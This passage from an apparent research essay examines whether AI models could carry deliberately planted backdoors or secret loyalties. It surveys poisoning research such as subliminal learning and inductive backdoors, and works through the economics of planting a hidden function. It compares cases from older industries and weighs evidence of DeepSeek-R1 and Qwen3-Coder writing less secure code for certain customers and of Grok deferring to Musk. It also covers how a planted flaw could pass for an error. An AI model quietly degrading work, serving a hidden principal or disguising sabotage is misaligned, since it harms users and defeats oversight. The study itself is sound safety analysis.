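R1 may have had weak safeguards. Four days before the post appeared, Fortune reported on tests of DeepSeek in which every jailbreak attempt succeeded (Dyos, 2025, *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*). If nearly any jailbreak works, we learn little about why this one did. R1 could also have known of Pliny from news and social media, and played a liberated AI because the user asked for one.

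A third possibility is that the model read Pliny's text during the conversation. According to The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, Pliny said he had done something similar with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max by using its search tool to fetch material he had put online months earlier. Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, called that indirect prompt injection, but said it could become data poisoning if a model were trained on the same repositories. This explanation applies to R1 only if its search tool was switched on, which Figueroa and Pliny deny.

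Even if DeepSeek did train on the collection, that would not make the result a planted backdoor. People publish jailbreaks for other people to use, and the post contains no evidence that Pliny wrote these to alter a future model. The R1 case has at least three ordinary explanations and shouldn't count as a known poisoning.

### Learning what the text does not mention

Poisoned examples need not resemble the behaviour they teach, because models generalise what they learn to cases outside the training data. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 208 examples that used nineteenth-century names for birds. When asked about other subjects, the model then behaved as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and it said that the United States had 38 states. The researchers tentatively suggest that this happened because GPT-4.1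 had been trained on many texts by nineteenth-century speakers and none by a modern speaker who uses Victorian names only for birds. The nineteenth-century character would therefore have been easier to adopt, and it fitted the examples equally well.

In an inductive backdoor, the model infers both the trigger and the payload in this way, and neither appears in the training data. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the benevolent goals of the robot in the later *Terminator* films. In the first film, set in 1984, the same actor plays a robot sent to kill. When told that the year was 1984, the model adopted the killer's goals, although neither that year nor those goals appeared in the training data.

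In a second test, researchers taught the model to imitate certain US presidents in response to strings of digits, with each president's number hidden at a fixed place in the string. Some of the resulting models could imitate presidents whose strings they had never seen, but others, trained with a different random starting point, could not. An outsider who depends on someone else's training run can't throw away the failures and try again, as a researcher can.

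In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The researchers report that the effect appeared only when teacher and student had the same base model, so it seems to depend on some similarity between their weights rather than on a code that any model could learn. Nature Asia's summary of the version published in *Nature* in 2026 adds that the mechanism is unclear and that the researchers consider traits such as a favourite animal simplistic.

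Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The results on OpenAI's models were among the most reliable, but outsiders can't easily check whether LoRA explains them because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

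Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report in *Phantom Transfer* that poisoned data made with a modified form of subliminal learning survived all 11 data-level defences they tried. The attack also worked when one model wrote the data and a different model learned from it. In a follow-up post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, they list Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom among the things they made models favour. Somebody would probably be more willing to pay for a covert bias towards a state or a politician than for one towards owls.

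In all these experiments, the researchers chose the fine-tuning data. A stranger who posts text on the web would first have to get a developer to fine-tune on the poisoned set. Souly and colleagues note that developers often buy fine-tuning data from contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, but they say few people have studied how practical this would be. Betley and colleagues did not test any defences or a realistic way to get poisoned data into a developer's fine-tuning set.

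### Could an outsider plant a loyalty?

The pretraining experiments planted fixed responses and simple preferences. A secretly loyal model would have to recognise an opportunity, choose an action that helps its principal and keep quiet about the reason. Hu and colleagues always used the same command as the payload, and they say it is an open question whether behaviour that a model cannot memorise as a string would survive later training equally well.

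Lamerton and Roger planted a narrow loyalty, but they fine-tuned their models directly and chose every example and counter-example. An outsider would need both kinds to be collected by the crawler and kept by the filters in roughly the right proportion, without knowing what else was in the training data. The outsider could not test the result until the developer released the model, when it would be too late to correct a loyalty that appeared for every user or for none.

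However, the work on generalisation suggests that an attacker might not need to spell out every situation. If training on texts about birds can make a model act Victorian, a modest number of suggestive texts might give a model a broad allegiance, and a more capable model would be better able to act on it. Forethought lists a version of this among its open research questions, asking whether innocuous-looking data can teach a model to insert a software flaw only where a reviewer would probably miss it. One of its two proposed ways to find out requires access to the model's weights midway through training, which an employee might have but an outsider would not.

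## Does the risk to reputation stop a developer from shipping one?

A developer's own staff face none of the obstacles that make an outsider's attempt uncertain, because they choose the training data, test the model before release and can start again if the function misfires. Apart from their scruples, the main deterrent is what would happen if someone found out.

### When planting would pay

Weighing the gain against the expected loss leaves out the cost of the work, and it treats exposure as a single event when detection and attribution are separate steps. In a fuller version of the inequality, planting a hidden function pays only if

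*G* > *C* + *d* × *a* × *L*

where *G* is the gain to whoever plants it, *C* is the cost of the work, *d* is the chance that somebody detects the function, *a* is the chance that an investigator can then prove it deliberate and trace it to its author, and *L* is the loss that exposure would bring. Invented figures for two very different actors give opposite answers.

| Invented figures | Listed company | Anonymous uploader |
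|---|---|---|
| Gain (*G*) | $500 million | $20,000 |
| Cost (*C*) | $5 million | $5,100 |
| Chance of detection (*d*) | 20% | 50% |
| Chance of attribution (*a*) | 50% | 2% |
| Loss if exposed (*L*) | $50 billion | $500,000 |
| *C* + *d* × *a* × *L* | $5.005 billion | $10,100 |
| Does it pay? | No | Yes |

The company would expect to lose about ten times what it gained. It would break even only if the chance that the function was both detected and attributed to the company fell to about 1%. The chance could fall that low if the function were well hidden and looked like an accident. For example, with a 10% chance of detection and a 5% chance of attribution, planting the function would cost the company $255 million on average and bring in $500 million.

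The uploader spends $100 on training and a week's labour worth $5,000. Better scanners alone would not deter him, because planting a malicious function would be profitable even if detection were certain. Raising the chance of attribution from 2% to 6% would be enough to deter him.

This calculation is simplified. It treats the gain as fixed, although a repository that detects a tampered file early may delete it before the uploader has stolen anything. It also assumes that a company loses nothing if investigators find the function but attribute it to error, although customers may well leave over an error. The loss may also come years after the gain. At a discount rate of 10%, a $50 billion loss ten years away is equivalent to a loss of about $19 billion today. Nobody knows *d* or *a*, so an optimist and a pessimist at the same company could reach opposite decisions.

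### Why a company might hold back

Customers of an AI company trust its models with source code, emails and business plans. Many could switch to a rival's model within days, and a government that suspected sabotage could ban the product from its offices. A company that expects to earn billions from these customers for years has little reason to risk that income for one hidden function.

Publishing the weights makes the risk last longer. The developer can't recall downloaded copies, and anyone can examine the same file years later with methods that didn't exist when it came out. If the chance of detection were a steady 3% a year, the cumulative chance would reach 26% after ten years, long after the model had stopped earning money. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers can retire a tampered model before any outsider has examined it. The risk to reputation is therefore a stronger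 deterrent for official open-weight releases than for hosted models, all else being equal.

Secrecy also depends on colleagues. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examined how a small group could use advanced AI to seize a state. They judged that, at the time, it was very difficult to give a prominent model a secret loyalty that serves its principal flexibly without anyone noticing, because the training would take so much technical work. But they thought a backdoor with a few preselected responses might well be possible.

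### Who gains and who takes the blame

Banerjee and Aarne list in a table the motives of nation-states, insiders and other possible attackers, and the consequences if they are caught. Their categories are more useful here when divided by who would take the blame.

| Who plants it | What they gain | Who bears the blame | Punishment they face |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company acting for profit | Sales, or favour with a powerful customer | The company | Lost customers, lawsuits, fines |
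| A company under state pressure | Contracts, or permission to keep operating | The company, if the state denies its part | Lost foreign customers; refusal may also bring punishment |
| A foreign service with an agent inside the company | Intelligence, sabotage, military advantage | The company at first, then the state if investigators trace the agent | Diplomatic costs and possible sanctions; prison for the agent |
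| An executive | Personal or political power | The company, and perhaps subordinates | Dismissal and prosecution, unless the executive controls the inquiry |
| A junior insider | Money, revenge or the success of a cause | The company | Prosecution and civil liability |
| An anonymous modifier of a downloaded model | Stolen credentials or access to machines | The original developer, the repository or nobody | A deleted account; prosecution if anyone identifies the person |

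Banerjee and Aarne think states are the most likely attackers of leading models and insiders are moderately likely ones. They leave profit-seeking criminals off their list of main threats because ransomware and theft pay better. A criminal could, for example, buy certain shares and then bias a model towards recommending them, but couldn't predict how many traders would follow its advice, and regulators look for unusual trades. But their report concerns leading models, and someone who spends $100 altering a downloaded copy needs a much smaller return.

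The law may not deter insiders as much as the table implies. Banerjee and Aarne write that the US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies if a foreign government is involved, but that prosecutors would otherwise probably turn to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. As far as they know, nobody has tested in court whether that law covers an employee who sabotages a model using legitimate job access.

Davidson and colleagues think that a secretly loyal model would most likely serve an executive at a leading AI developer, though it could also serve an official, a senior employee or a foreign adversary. They expect rival powers to have some insiders in each other's top AI projects. A few insiders could accomplish a lot if their home country supported them with hacking and research into planting loyalties.

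The inequality is little reassurance when an executive hopes to take over a country. The possible gain is enormous, and the loss would apply only if the attempt failed, because someone who succeeded would control the police and the courts. Davidson and colleagues don't say how many people would try, but they suggest that some leaders might consider it only if a clear opportunity arose.

### Pressure from governments

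China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work. A Chinese developer that received a secret request would have little chance of fighting it publicly. The law does not mention planting functions in AI models, though, and the Chinese government has denied that it makes companies install backdoors.

Western governments have compulsory powers too. Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016, a minister can order a company to maintain a technical means of accessing data and forbid it from revealing the order. In February 2025, after newspapers reported that Apple had received such an order, the company withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from British users. Australia passed a similar law in 2018, but that law bars officials from demanding a "systemic weakness". In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order requiring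 Apple to write software that would weaken the protection on a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple contested the order in public, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way into the phone.

None of these laws was written for AI models, and it is unclear how far a government could stretch them. Independent courts and a free press make it easier for a company to resist, so Apple was better placed to do so in 2016 than a firm in Shenzhen would be. These protections help much less when the order is secret or the company cooperates willingly.

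Government pressure can increase what a developer gains by shipping a hidden function and reduce what it risks. A company that refuses may lose its licence or its contracts, so it gains by complying even if the function itself is worth nothing to it. A government that wants the function can also shield the company from prosecution at home. Foreign customers can still leave, so a developer with large sales abroad has more reason to resist than one that sells mainly to its own government.

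### Volkswagen's emissions software

The known precedents from older industries are all schemes that eventually became public. They exclude schemes that are still secret and those that a company abandoned because the risk seemed too high. They therefore can't be used to estimate how often deterrence works, but they do show who bore the consequences when it failed.

Volkswagen, a large company with a valuable brand, was not deterred from cheating on emissions tests. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* describes how its engineers began designing a diesel engine for the American market in 2006. They could not design one that met the limits on nitrogen oxides and also attracted enough customers, so they wrote software to cheat the test. Regulators tested cars on rollers, using a published pattern of speeds. The software kept the car within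 the limits when it recognised that pattern, but cut back the emission controls on the road, where the car produced up to 40 times the permitted amount. An AI model that similarly recognised tests and behaved differently outside them would have a sleeper behaviour.

The deception lasted about nine years. West Virginia University began to expose it in March 2014 by publishing measurements from cars on the road. Volkswagen admitted the cheating to American regulators in September 2015, and its *Annual Report 2025* puts the number of cars with the engine type at roughly 11 million worldwide. *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal* (Connor, 2025) reports that the company estimated the total cost at more than €30 billion, or about €2,700 per car. A German court convicted four former managers of fraud in May 2025 and sentenced two of them to prison, one for four and a half years.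 All four have appealed.

A loss of that size should have deterred any company, but the people dealing with the problem apparently didn't expect it. According to Volkswagen's annual report, in 2015 they thought the costs would resemble those of earlier cases at other carmakers and be "manageable", partly on the advice of an American law firm. Volkswagen has an interest in this account, because investors have accused it of disclosing the problem too late. The account also covers only the final months before the disclosure, not what the engineers expected in 2006. Still, a loss deters only people who foresee it, and the first AI company caught planting a hidden function will have had no earlier case from which to estimate its loss.

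### Crypto AG

Crypto AG made cipher machines in Switzerland, and governments trusted it partly because it seemed neutral. In 1970 the CIA and the West German intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company for $5.75 million. Crypto AG sold equipment to more than 120 countries, and the agencies could break the codes that its rigged machines produced. The BND left in about 1993, and the CIA stayed until 2018.

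Customers kept buying the machines that exposed them. Sales rose from 15 million Swiss francs in 1970 to more than 51 million in 1975, according to an internal CIA history quoted in *The intelligence coup of the century — V*, part of The News International's reprint of a *Washington Post* investigation.

Some people suspected that Crypto AG's cipher machines were rigged long before anyone had proof. The News International's *The intelligence coup of the century-6* reports that Peter Frutiger, an engineer at the company, fixed the weaknesses for Syrian customers, apparently without permission. The NSA, the American code-breaking agency, complained that it could no longer read Syria's diplomatic messages, and the chief executive fired Frutiger in 1977. DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* recounts that Iran arrested the salesman Hans Bühler in 1992 and held him for almost a year,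 although he was innocent. When former employees told journalists in 1994 that the machines were rigged, the company called the accusations "pure invention" and stayed in business for more than two decades. Journalists who had obtained the CIA history of the operation exposed the scheme in February 2020.

By then, the original company no longer existed. Switzerland revoked the export licence of Crypto International, the Swedish-owned business that had taken over its name. Swissinfo reports that parliamentary auditors criticised this decision. According to SecurityWeek, the same inquiry found that Swiss intelligence had known of the foreign services' involvement since 1993, but the Swiss government had not heard until late 2019. The News International's *The intelligence coup of the century-III* reports that Juerg Spoerndli, a former Crypto engineer, said he realised he had cheated his clients,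 while Bobby Ray Inman, a former NSA director, had no qualms.

The risk to a company's reputation is supposed to deter it from planting something. In this case, a good reputation also made planting more useful, because a rigged machine from a distrusted maker would have been worthless for spying. The company's real owners could sacrifice its reputation once they no longer needed it. A state that secretly controlled an AI developer could reason the same way.

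### Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption needs random numbers that an eavesdropper can't predict. Dual_EC_DRBG is a method of generating them that the NSA helped develop, and NIST adopted it as a standard in 2006. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever chose the method's two fixed constants could have kept a secret number that would let them predict later output from a short sample. Shumow and Ferguson said they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor.

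The method stayed in the standard for years after that. In September 2013 newspapers reported that documents leaked by the NSA contractor Edward Snowden described a programme to weaken commercial encryption. NIST advised people that month to stop using the method, and withdrew it from the standard the next year. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the method the default in one of its products. RSA denied that it had knowingly adopted a flawed generator.

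NIST and RSA lost credibility, while the NSA was embarrassed but not prosecuted. Customers suffered too. In 2015 the network-equipment maker Juniper disclosed unauthorised code in its firewalls, and researchers found that intruders had replaced one of the constants with their own, which let them use a weakness that may have been meant for one government.

### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a free compression tool found on most Linux computers. For years a volunteer named Lasse Collin maintained it almost alone. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing in 2021, while other accounts, possibly belonging to the same person or group, urged Collin to hand over some of the work. Jia Tan became a maintainer and in February 2024 released a version with a hidden way into servers, usable only by the holder of a particular digital key.

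Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published his findings on 29 March, five weeks after the release. The tampered version had reached mostly test editions of Linux, so the damage was small. Volunteers and Linux distributors had to clean up. Jia Tan was an invented name, and whoever used it lost the name and nearly three years' work. Nobody has publicly established who that was.

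The code was open to anyone, as the weights of an open-weight model are, and that helped Freund find the backdoor. But he was lucky that the backdoor slowed his machine. A language model normally does about the same amount of arithmetic for each word regardless of what it has learned, so a function hidden in its weights need not slow it down.

### How a planted function passes for an error

Attribution failed in opposite ways in the last two cases. Everyone knew which agency was behind Dual_EC_DRBG, but for six years outsiders couldn't prove that it had planted a backdoor. The XZ code was clearly deliberate, but the culprit was known only by a pseudonym. With an AI model, investigators may be unable to prove either that a malicious function was planted on purpose or who planted it.

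Suppose a sound coding model puts an exploitable flaw in 5% of the programs it writes, and a sabotaged model does so in 6% of those it writes for its target. A tester would need to examine more than 8,000 programs from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Even then, the tester would only have found a difference in quality, which a poor batch of training data could also explain.

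Because outsiders can poison training data, a developer caught with a backdoored model can blame text from the web, a data contractor or the base model it started from. Secret loyalties can have innocent explanations too. A model may favour its company's founder because its training data contained a lot of praise for him, and a researcher could claim that transcripts from a legitimate model organism got into the training data by mistake. Careful records of who changed the data would weaken these excuses.

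Volkswagen employees used a similar defence for about 18 months. The Department of Justice found that they gave regulators test results and presentations that blamed innocent mechanical and technical problems. They also described a software update as an improvement to the cars, when it in fact refined the cheating. The tactic gained them time, but the conspiracy to which the company agreed to plead guilty included misleading the regulators. Prosecutors also charged the company with obstruction of justice for destroying documents.

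Some hidden functions are easier to pass off as accidents than others. A slight slant or a few extra bugs could easily be accidental. A backdoor that needs three unlikely conditions to activate is much harder to explain that way, and so is a training set full of counter-examples like the ones Lamerton and Roger used to teach their models when to hold back. Making a function harder to detect may therefore make it easier to prove deliberate if someone finds it.

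### Insiders and the company's reputation

In 2021 Volkswagen's former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, agreed to pay the company €11.2 million over the diesel scandal. Bloomberg Law's *VW Loses Top Court Case Over Diesel Deal With Ex-CEO* (2025) puts the scandal's cost to Volkswagen at more than €30 billion, roughly 2,700 times as much. A German court has since ruled that the shareholders' approval of the agreement may be void. Winterkorn denies responsibility, but Connor reports that prosecutors alleged he knew of the illegal software by May 2014. Volkswagen says its management board learned of it only in the summer of 2015.

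If the company is right, the people who planted the software risked their own salaries, careers and freedom, which are serious losses but far smaller than €30 billion. A junior engineer at an AI company is in the same position, and a foreign intelligence service could offer that engineer money and a new life abroad. The risk to the company's reputation would then deter only the managers who should be supervising the engineer.

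Today an executive would probably need other people's help to plant a sophisticated secret loyalty, and any of them might object. If twenty people have to know, and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 33%. Davidson and colleagues expect this protection to weaken as AI systems take over AI research. An executive could tell those systems to do the work, and one secretly loyal generation could then build the same loyalty into the next. Davidson and colleagues recommend that research models refuse to help plant secret loyalties, and that developers keep versions without such safeguards out of reach of even their own senior executives.

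## What has been found in released models?

We can't tell from incentives alone whether somebody has already released a model with a hidden function, so researchers have studied how released models behave. Several models treat some users or subjects differently from others, but showing that anyone intended the difference is much harder than finding it.

### What would show intent

Four kinds of evidence would point to a deliberate function. First, the behaviour should depend on a specific condition, such as the mention of a certain country, and stop when a tester removes that condition. Second, the tester should run enough trials to rule out chance, with controls that separate the suspected condition from similar ones. For instance, if a model writes worse code for the American government, the tester should check whether it also does so for the Chinese government. Third, no innocent explanation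 should fit the results equally well. Fourth, there should be evidence from inside the developer, such as poisoned training data, a log of who added it, a written order or a confession.

The strongest evidence that a flaw was planted deliberately comes from inside the organization responsible. An accidental flaw can also depend on a very specific condition and appear reliably in a careful experiment, and outsiders rarely know enough about a model's training to rule out every innocent cause. Volkswagen's guilt became certain when the company admitted it, and Crypto AG's when journalists obtained the CIA's own history of the operation.

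### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive customers

The Chinese company DeepSeek released the open-weight model R1 in January 2025. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, reports that R1 wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive. CrowdStrike ran the full model itself, so no filter on DeepSeek's servers could affect the results.

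The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 versions of the standing instructions. In one version, for example, they told R1 that it was generating code for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. None of these details was relevant to the task. They sent R1 each combination five times, 30,250 prompts in total, and had another language model grade the security of each program. Judged against a person's grades for 85 of the programs, the grading model was 91% accurate in identifying vulnerable code.

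When the request included no political or other extra detail, 19% of R1's programs were vulnerable. The rate rose to 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. Mentions of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China, and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned there, also made the code significantly less secure.

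The condition therefore makes the behaviour more likely but does not reliably trigger it. Nearly three-quarters of the programs written for the Tibetan customer were sound, whereas many backdoors planted in laboratory experiments work almost every time.

On its own, the Tibetan result could be a coincidence. Each version of the instructions produced 250 programs. If the programs are independent, two sets of 250 would differ by that much about 3% of the time by chance, so 120 comparisons would produce three or four such gaps. But chance gaps would be unlikely to fall on Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong together. CrowdStrike did not publish a rate for every version, and one of those missing is an important control, in which the customer was run by the Islamic State. If R1 also wrote worse code for that customer, it may do so for any group it associates with wrongdoing, whether or not Beijing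 opposes the group.

CrowdStrike offers an innocent explanation but says it lacks the information to confirm this. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have trained R1 to comply. That training could have taught the model to associate certain names with bad things, and the association could have made its code less secure, which would be a case of emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 specifically to write insecure code.

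R1's refusals fit that explanation better than sabotage. It declined to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. Sometimes it worked out a detailed plan in its visible reasoning and then replied only that it couldn't help. A saboteur would want the model to accept the job, because a customer who gets a refusal can go to another model.

Some of the flaws were also too obvious to be useful to a spy. In a follow-up test, R1 built a website for a Uyghur group with a sign-up form and an administrator's page but no login check, so anyone could open that page and read the users' data. The same request for a football fan club produced milder flaws. A spy who wanted lasting access to the Uyghur group's data would have preferred a flaw that was harder to notice.

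Still, a motive is easy to imagine, because security researchers have traced many hacking campaigns against Tibetan and Uyghur groups to China. But there is no evidence from inside DeepSeek.

### Qwen3-Coder and the American government

A hidden function that served Beijing would be more useful to it if it harmed the American government. CrowdStrike included customers based in the USA in its tests but did not list them among those that received worse code. Booz Allen, an American consultancy and government contractor, tested for such harm directly in *What's in America's Code?* (2026). In May 2026 it asked four Chinese models and one American model to write software such as an internal administration tool, and compared their code for an unspecified customer with their code for a US government agency.

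| Model | Developer | Change in vulnerability score for the US government |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | Alibaba | +130% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | MiniMax | +20% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | +5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | −18% |

Qwen3-Coder's score more than doubled. This result needs an explanation, because one would expect any mention of a government agency to make a model more careful, as it apparently did with Claude. Booz Allen adds that the flaws were often in code that looked correct. But it saw no model insert a backdoor into the code, and says it has no proof that the flaws were deliberate.

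Kimi K2.5 is evidence against a general rule about Chinese models. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* reports that it had the lowest vulnerability score of the five models, below Claude's. If Beijing ordered every Chinese developer to sabotage American government software, Kimi's developer, Moonshot, either disobeyed or failed. This doesn't clear Alibaba, which could have acted alone.

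Only 1,016 of the 3,389 test runs counted in Booz Allen's technical appendix received a vulnerability score. If those were spread evenly over five models and 27 conditions, each combination would have seven or eight. Booz Allen repeated its main tests more often than that, up to 15 times, but published no margins of error. DeepSeek's 5% could easily be noise. Qwen's 130% is harder to dismiss, although a few very bad programs can greatly change the average in a sample this small.

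One of the 27 conditions, a Chinese central government agency, would be the most useful control, but Booz Allen reports no vulnerability scores for it. If Qwen wrote equally vulnerable code for that agency, the cause would be something about government work in general. For example, the model might write longer programs with more features for government agencies, giving it more chances to make mistakes.

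Booz Allen did use a matched control for refusals, pairing requests for American military and police tools aimed at China with similar requests aimed at Russia. According to the appendix, every Chinese model refused the Chinese version and accepted the Russian one "in all cases". That can't be literally true, because in the same study DeepSeek refused only 8% of the China-related tasks, Kimi 32%, Qwen 54% and MiniMax 80%. The models may well favour China in their refusals, but refusing is a poor method of sabotage because the customer can see it.

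Some of the models write out their reasoning, and MiniMax's comes closest to evidence from inside a model. When Booz Allen asked MiniMax for air-defence software, its reasoning included a rule against helping with military work, but it still wrote the code, with more errors than usual. Booz Allen suspects that such models quietly degrade their work. But the rule covers military systems in general and requires the model to refuse, not to add flaws. A model with conflicting reasons to refuse and to comply might also do a poor job without being instructed to.

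Help Net Security notes that Booz Allen sells AI evaluation and technology services to government, so it stands to gain from demand for testing. The figures could still be right, but it would be valuable for someone without that interest to repeat the work. The four Chinese developers did not respond to questions from Fox News.

### What the US government tested

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, is the US government's main tester of Chinese models. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the government asked CAISI to evaluate the risks of adversaries' AI systems, including possible backdoors, Cybersecurity Dive reported. CAISI's published work has mostly covered other questions.

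In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that on one dataset DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

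CAISI next tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on a larger set of questions, so the scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. The model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

These results show a political slant that depends on language and subject, with the American models serving as a control. Part of the slant probably comes from training on censored Chinese text, which would require no decision by the developer. But Chinese developers are also legally required to make their models follow the official line, so much of it is presumably deliberate. Because this requirement is public, the slant is a poor example of a hidden function. Still, a user outside China who has never heard of the regulations may be unaware of the slant, particularly when using someone else's product built on the model.

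CAISI's results don't support the claim in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that CAISI has found this alignment deepening with every new Chinese model, in both English and Chinese. Kimi K2 Thinking was about as censored in Chinese as a DeepSeek model released six months earlier, and relatively uncensored in English. CAISI's next three publications on Chinese models included no scores for political narratives.

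Those publications dealt mainly with what the models could do and how easily people could misuse them. CAISI (2026) measured the abilities and price of DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covered that model's abilities, safeguards, and resistance to malicious instructions in emails and documents. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered that model's hacking skills.

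None of the five publications mentions a search for backdoors. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own servers from downloaded weights, so it could have carried out a white-box audit, and it may have done so without publishing the results.

NIST reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as leading American ones to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were given. In tests, the agents downloaded malware and gave away passwords. This weakness is serious, but anyone can exploit it, whereas someone who plants a backdoor would normally want to be the only one able to use it. The weakness also seems fixable, because GLM-5.2 resisted every publicly available attack of this kind that CAISI tried.

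### Grok and Elon Musk

The clearest evidence of deliberate, undisclosed tampering comes from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's American company xAI. In February 2025 users got Grok to reveal its standing instructions, which included a line telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The company removed the line, and an xAI executive said that an employee had added it without approval.

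On 14 May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked about unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions early that morning, directing it to give a particular answer on a political topic. The company said the change had bypassed its review process, and promised to publish the instructions from then on and to monitor Grok around the clock.

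In both cases the developer confirmed that a person had made the change deliberately. Both changes were to the model's standing instructions, not its weights. These instructions are ordinary text, so a user who obtains them can read the offending line and the company can delete it. The May change also activated on a great many unrelated questions, which is why users noticed it within hours. If it had activated only on questions about South Africa, it might have lasted much longer.

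Grok 4, released in July 2025, looked more like a model with a secret loyalty. When users asked for its opinion on subjects such as Israel and the Palestinians, its visible search record showed that it sometimes looked for Musk's posts before answering. The programmer Simon Willison examined its instructions and found none to do this. He suggested that Grok had identified xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner, and inferred that Musk's opinion mattered. xAI gave much the same explanation and changed the instructions to stop the behaviour.

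The behaviour favoured one person and appeared under a fairly specific condition, when users asked what Grok itself thought. But the evidence came from individual conversations, not a controlled experiment, and Willison's explanation doesn't require anyone to have planted the behaviour. Anyone who had deliberately trained Grok to defer to Musk would have had good reason to hide the searches. The case shows that a model can acquire something like loyalty from facts about its maker.

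Grok has since drawn comparisons with Chinese models. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025), for example, appeared the week after CrowdStrike published its study.

### Confirmed and unconfirmed cases

As of the end of July 2026, no one had publicly confirmed a deliberate backdoor in the weights of a major developer's official release. Albergotti (2026) wrote in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that officials' fear of data-stealing backdoors in Chinese models had "never been established with any solid evidence".

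| Case | Specific condition | Controls | Innocent explanation | Evidence from inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1's insecure code | Sensitive groups and places, as a shift in the average | Large test, but most rates unpublished | A side effect of political training | None |
| Qwen3-Coder's insecure code | A US government customer | Small test; no scores for a Chinese government customer | Longer programs, or a few bad ones | None |
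| Political narratives in Chinese models | Political questions, especially in Chinese | American models given the same questions | Censored training text explains some of it | A public law requires it |
| Changes to Grok's instructions | Sources critical of Musk or Trump in February; almost anything in May | Not needed, since the cause was readable text | None | xAI said an individual made each change |
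| Grok 4 searching for Musk's views | Requests for its own opinion | Individual conversations only | The model knew who owned its maker | xAI said it was unintended |

Two other claims about DeepSeek are sometimes treated as proof of a backdoor. One is that Pliny the Liberator poisoned R1, but ordinary explanations haven't been ruled out. The other appears in the Center for Internet Security's *DeepSeek*, which says that researchers discovered an apparently intentional backdoor in DeepSeek's code with links to servers controlled by the Chinese government. That claim is about program code that transmits data. Weights can't contact a server unless other software carries out the model's commands, so the claim isn't evidence about what R1 learned in training.

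Gradient Flow's *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?* reports that the security company HiddenLayer analyzed R1 itself and found no backdoors specific to the model's country of origin. That is mildly reassuring, but Gradient Flow doesn't say whether the same analysis would have detected a backdoor planted as a test.

### Why finding nothing proves little

A clean result is more reassuring when the search was more likely to find a backdoor if there was one. Suppose one released model in 50 contains a backdoor, and a search would find it 10% of the time. After a search that finds nothing, the chance that the model has a backdoor falls from 2% to 1.8%. If the search would find it 90% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to 0.2%. These figures are invented, but the success rate of current searches is probably much closer to 10% than to 90%.

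CrowdStrike tested 121 versions of its instructions and Booz Allen tested 27 conditions, and both chose them by guessing what the Chinese government might care about. Neither would have found a trigger as specific as the name of one company's internal project. Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical case in which a foreign intelligence service already has agents inside the target organisation, and those agents put the trigger phrase into the organisation's files.

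Ordinary buyers are even less likely to detect a shift like R1's, from 19% to 27.2%. Booz Allen says most companies run each test prompt only once before adopting a model, but a tester would need about 410 programs from each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift that large at the usual 5% significance level.

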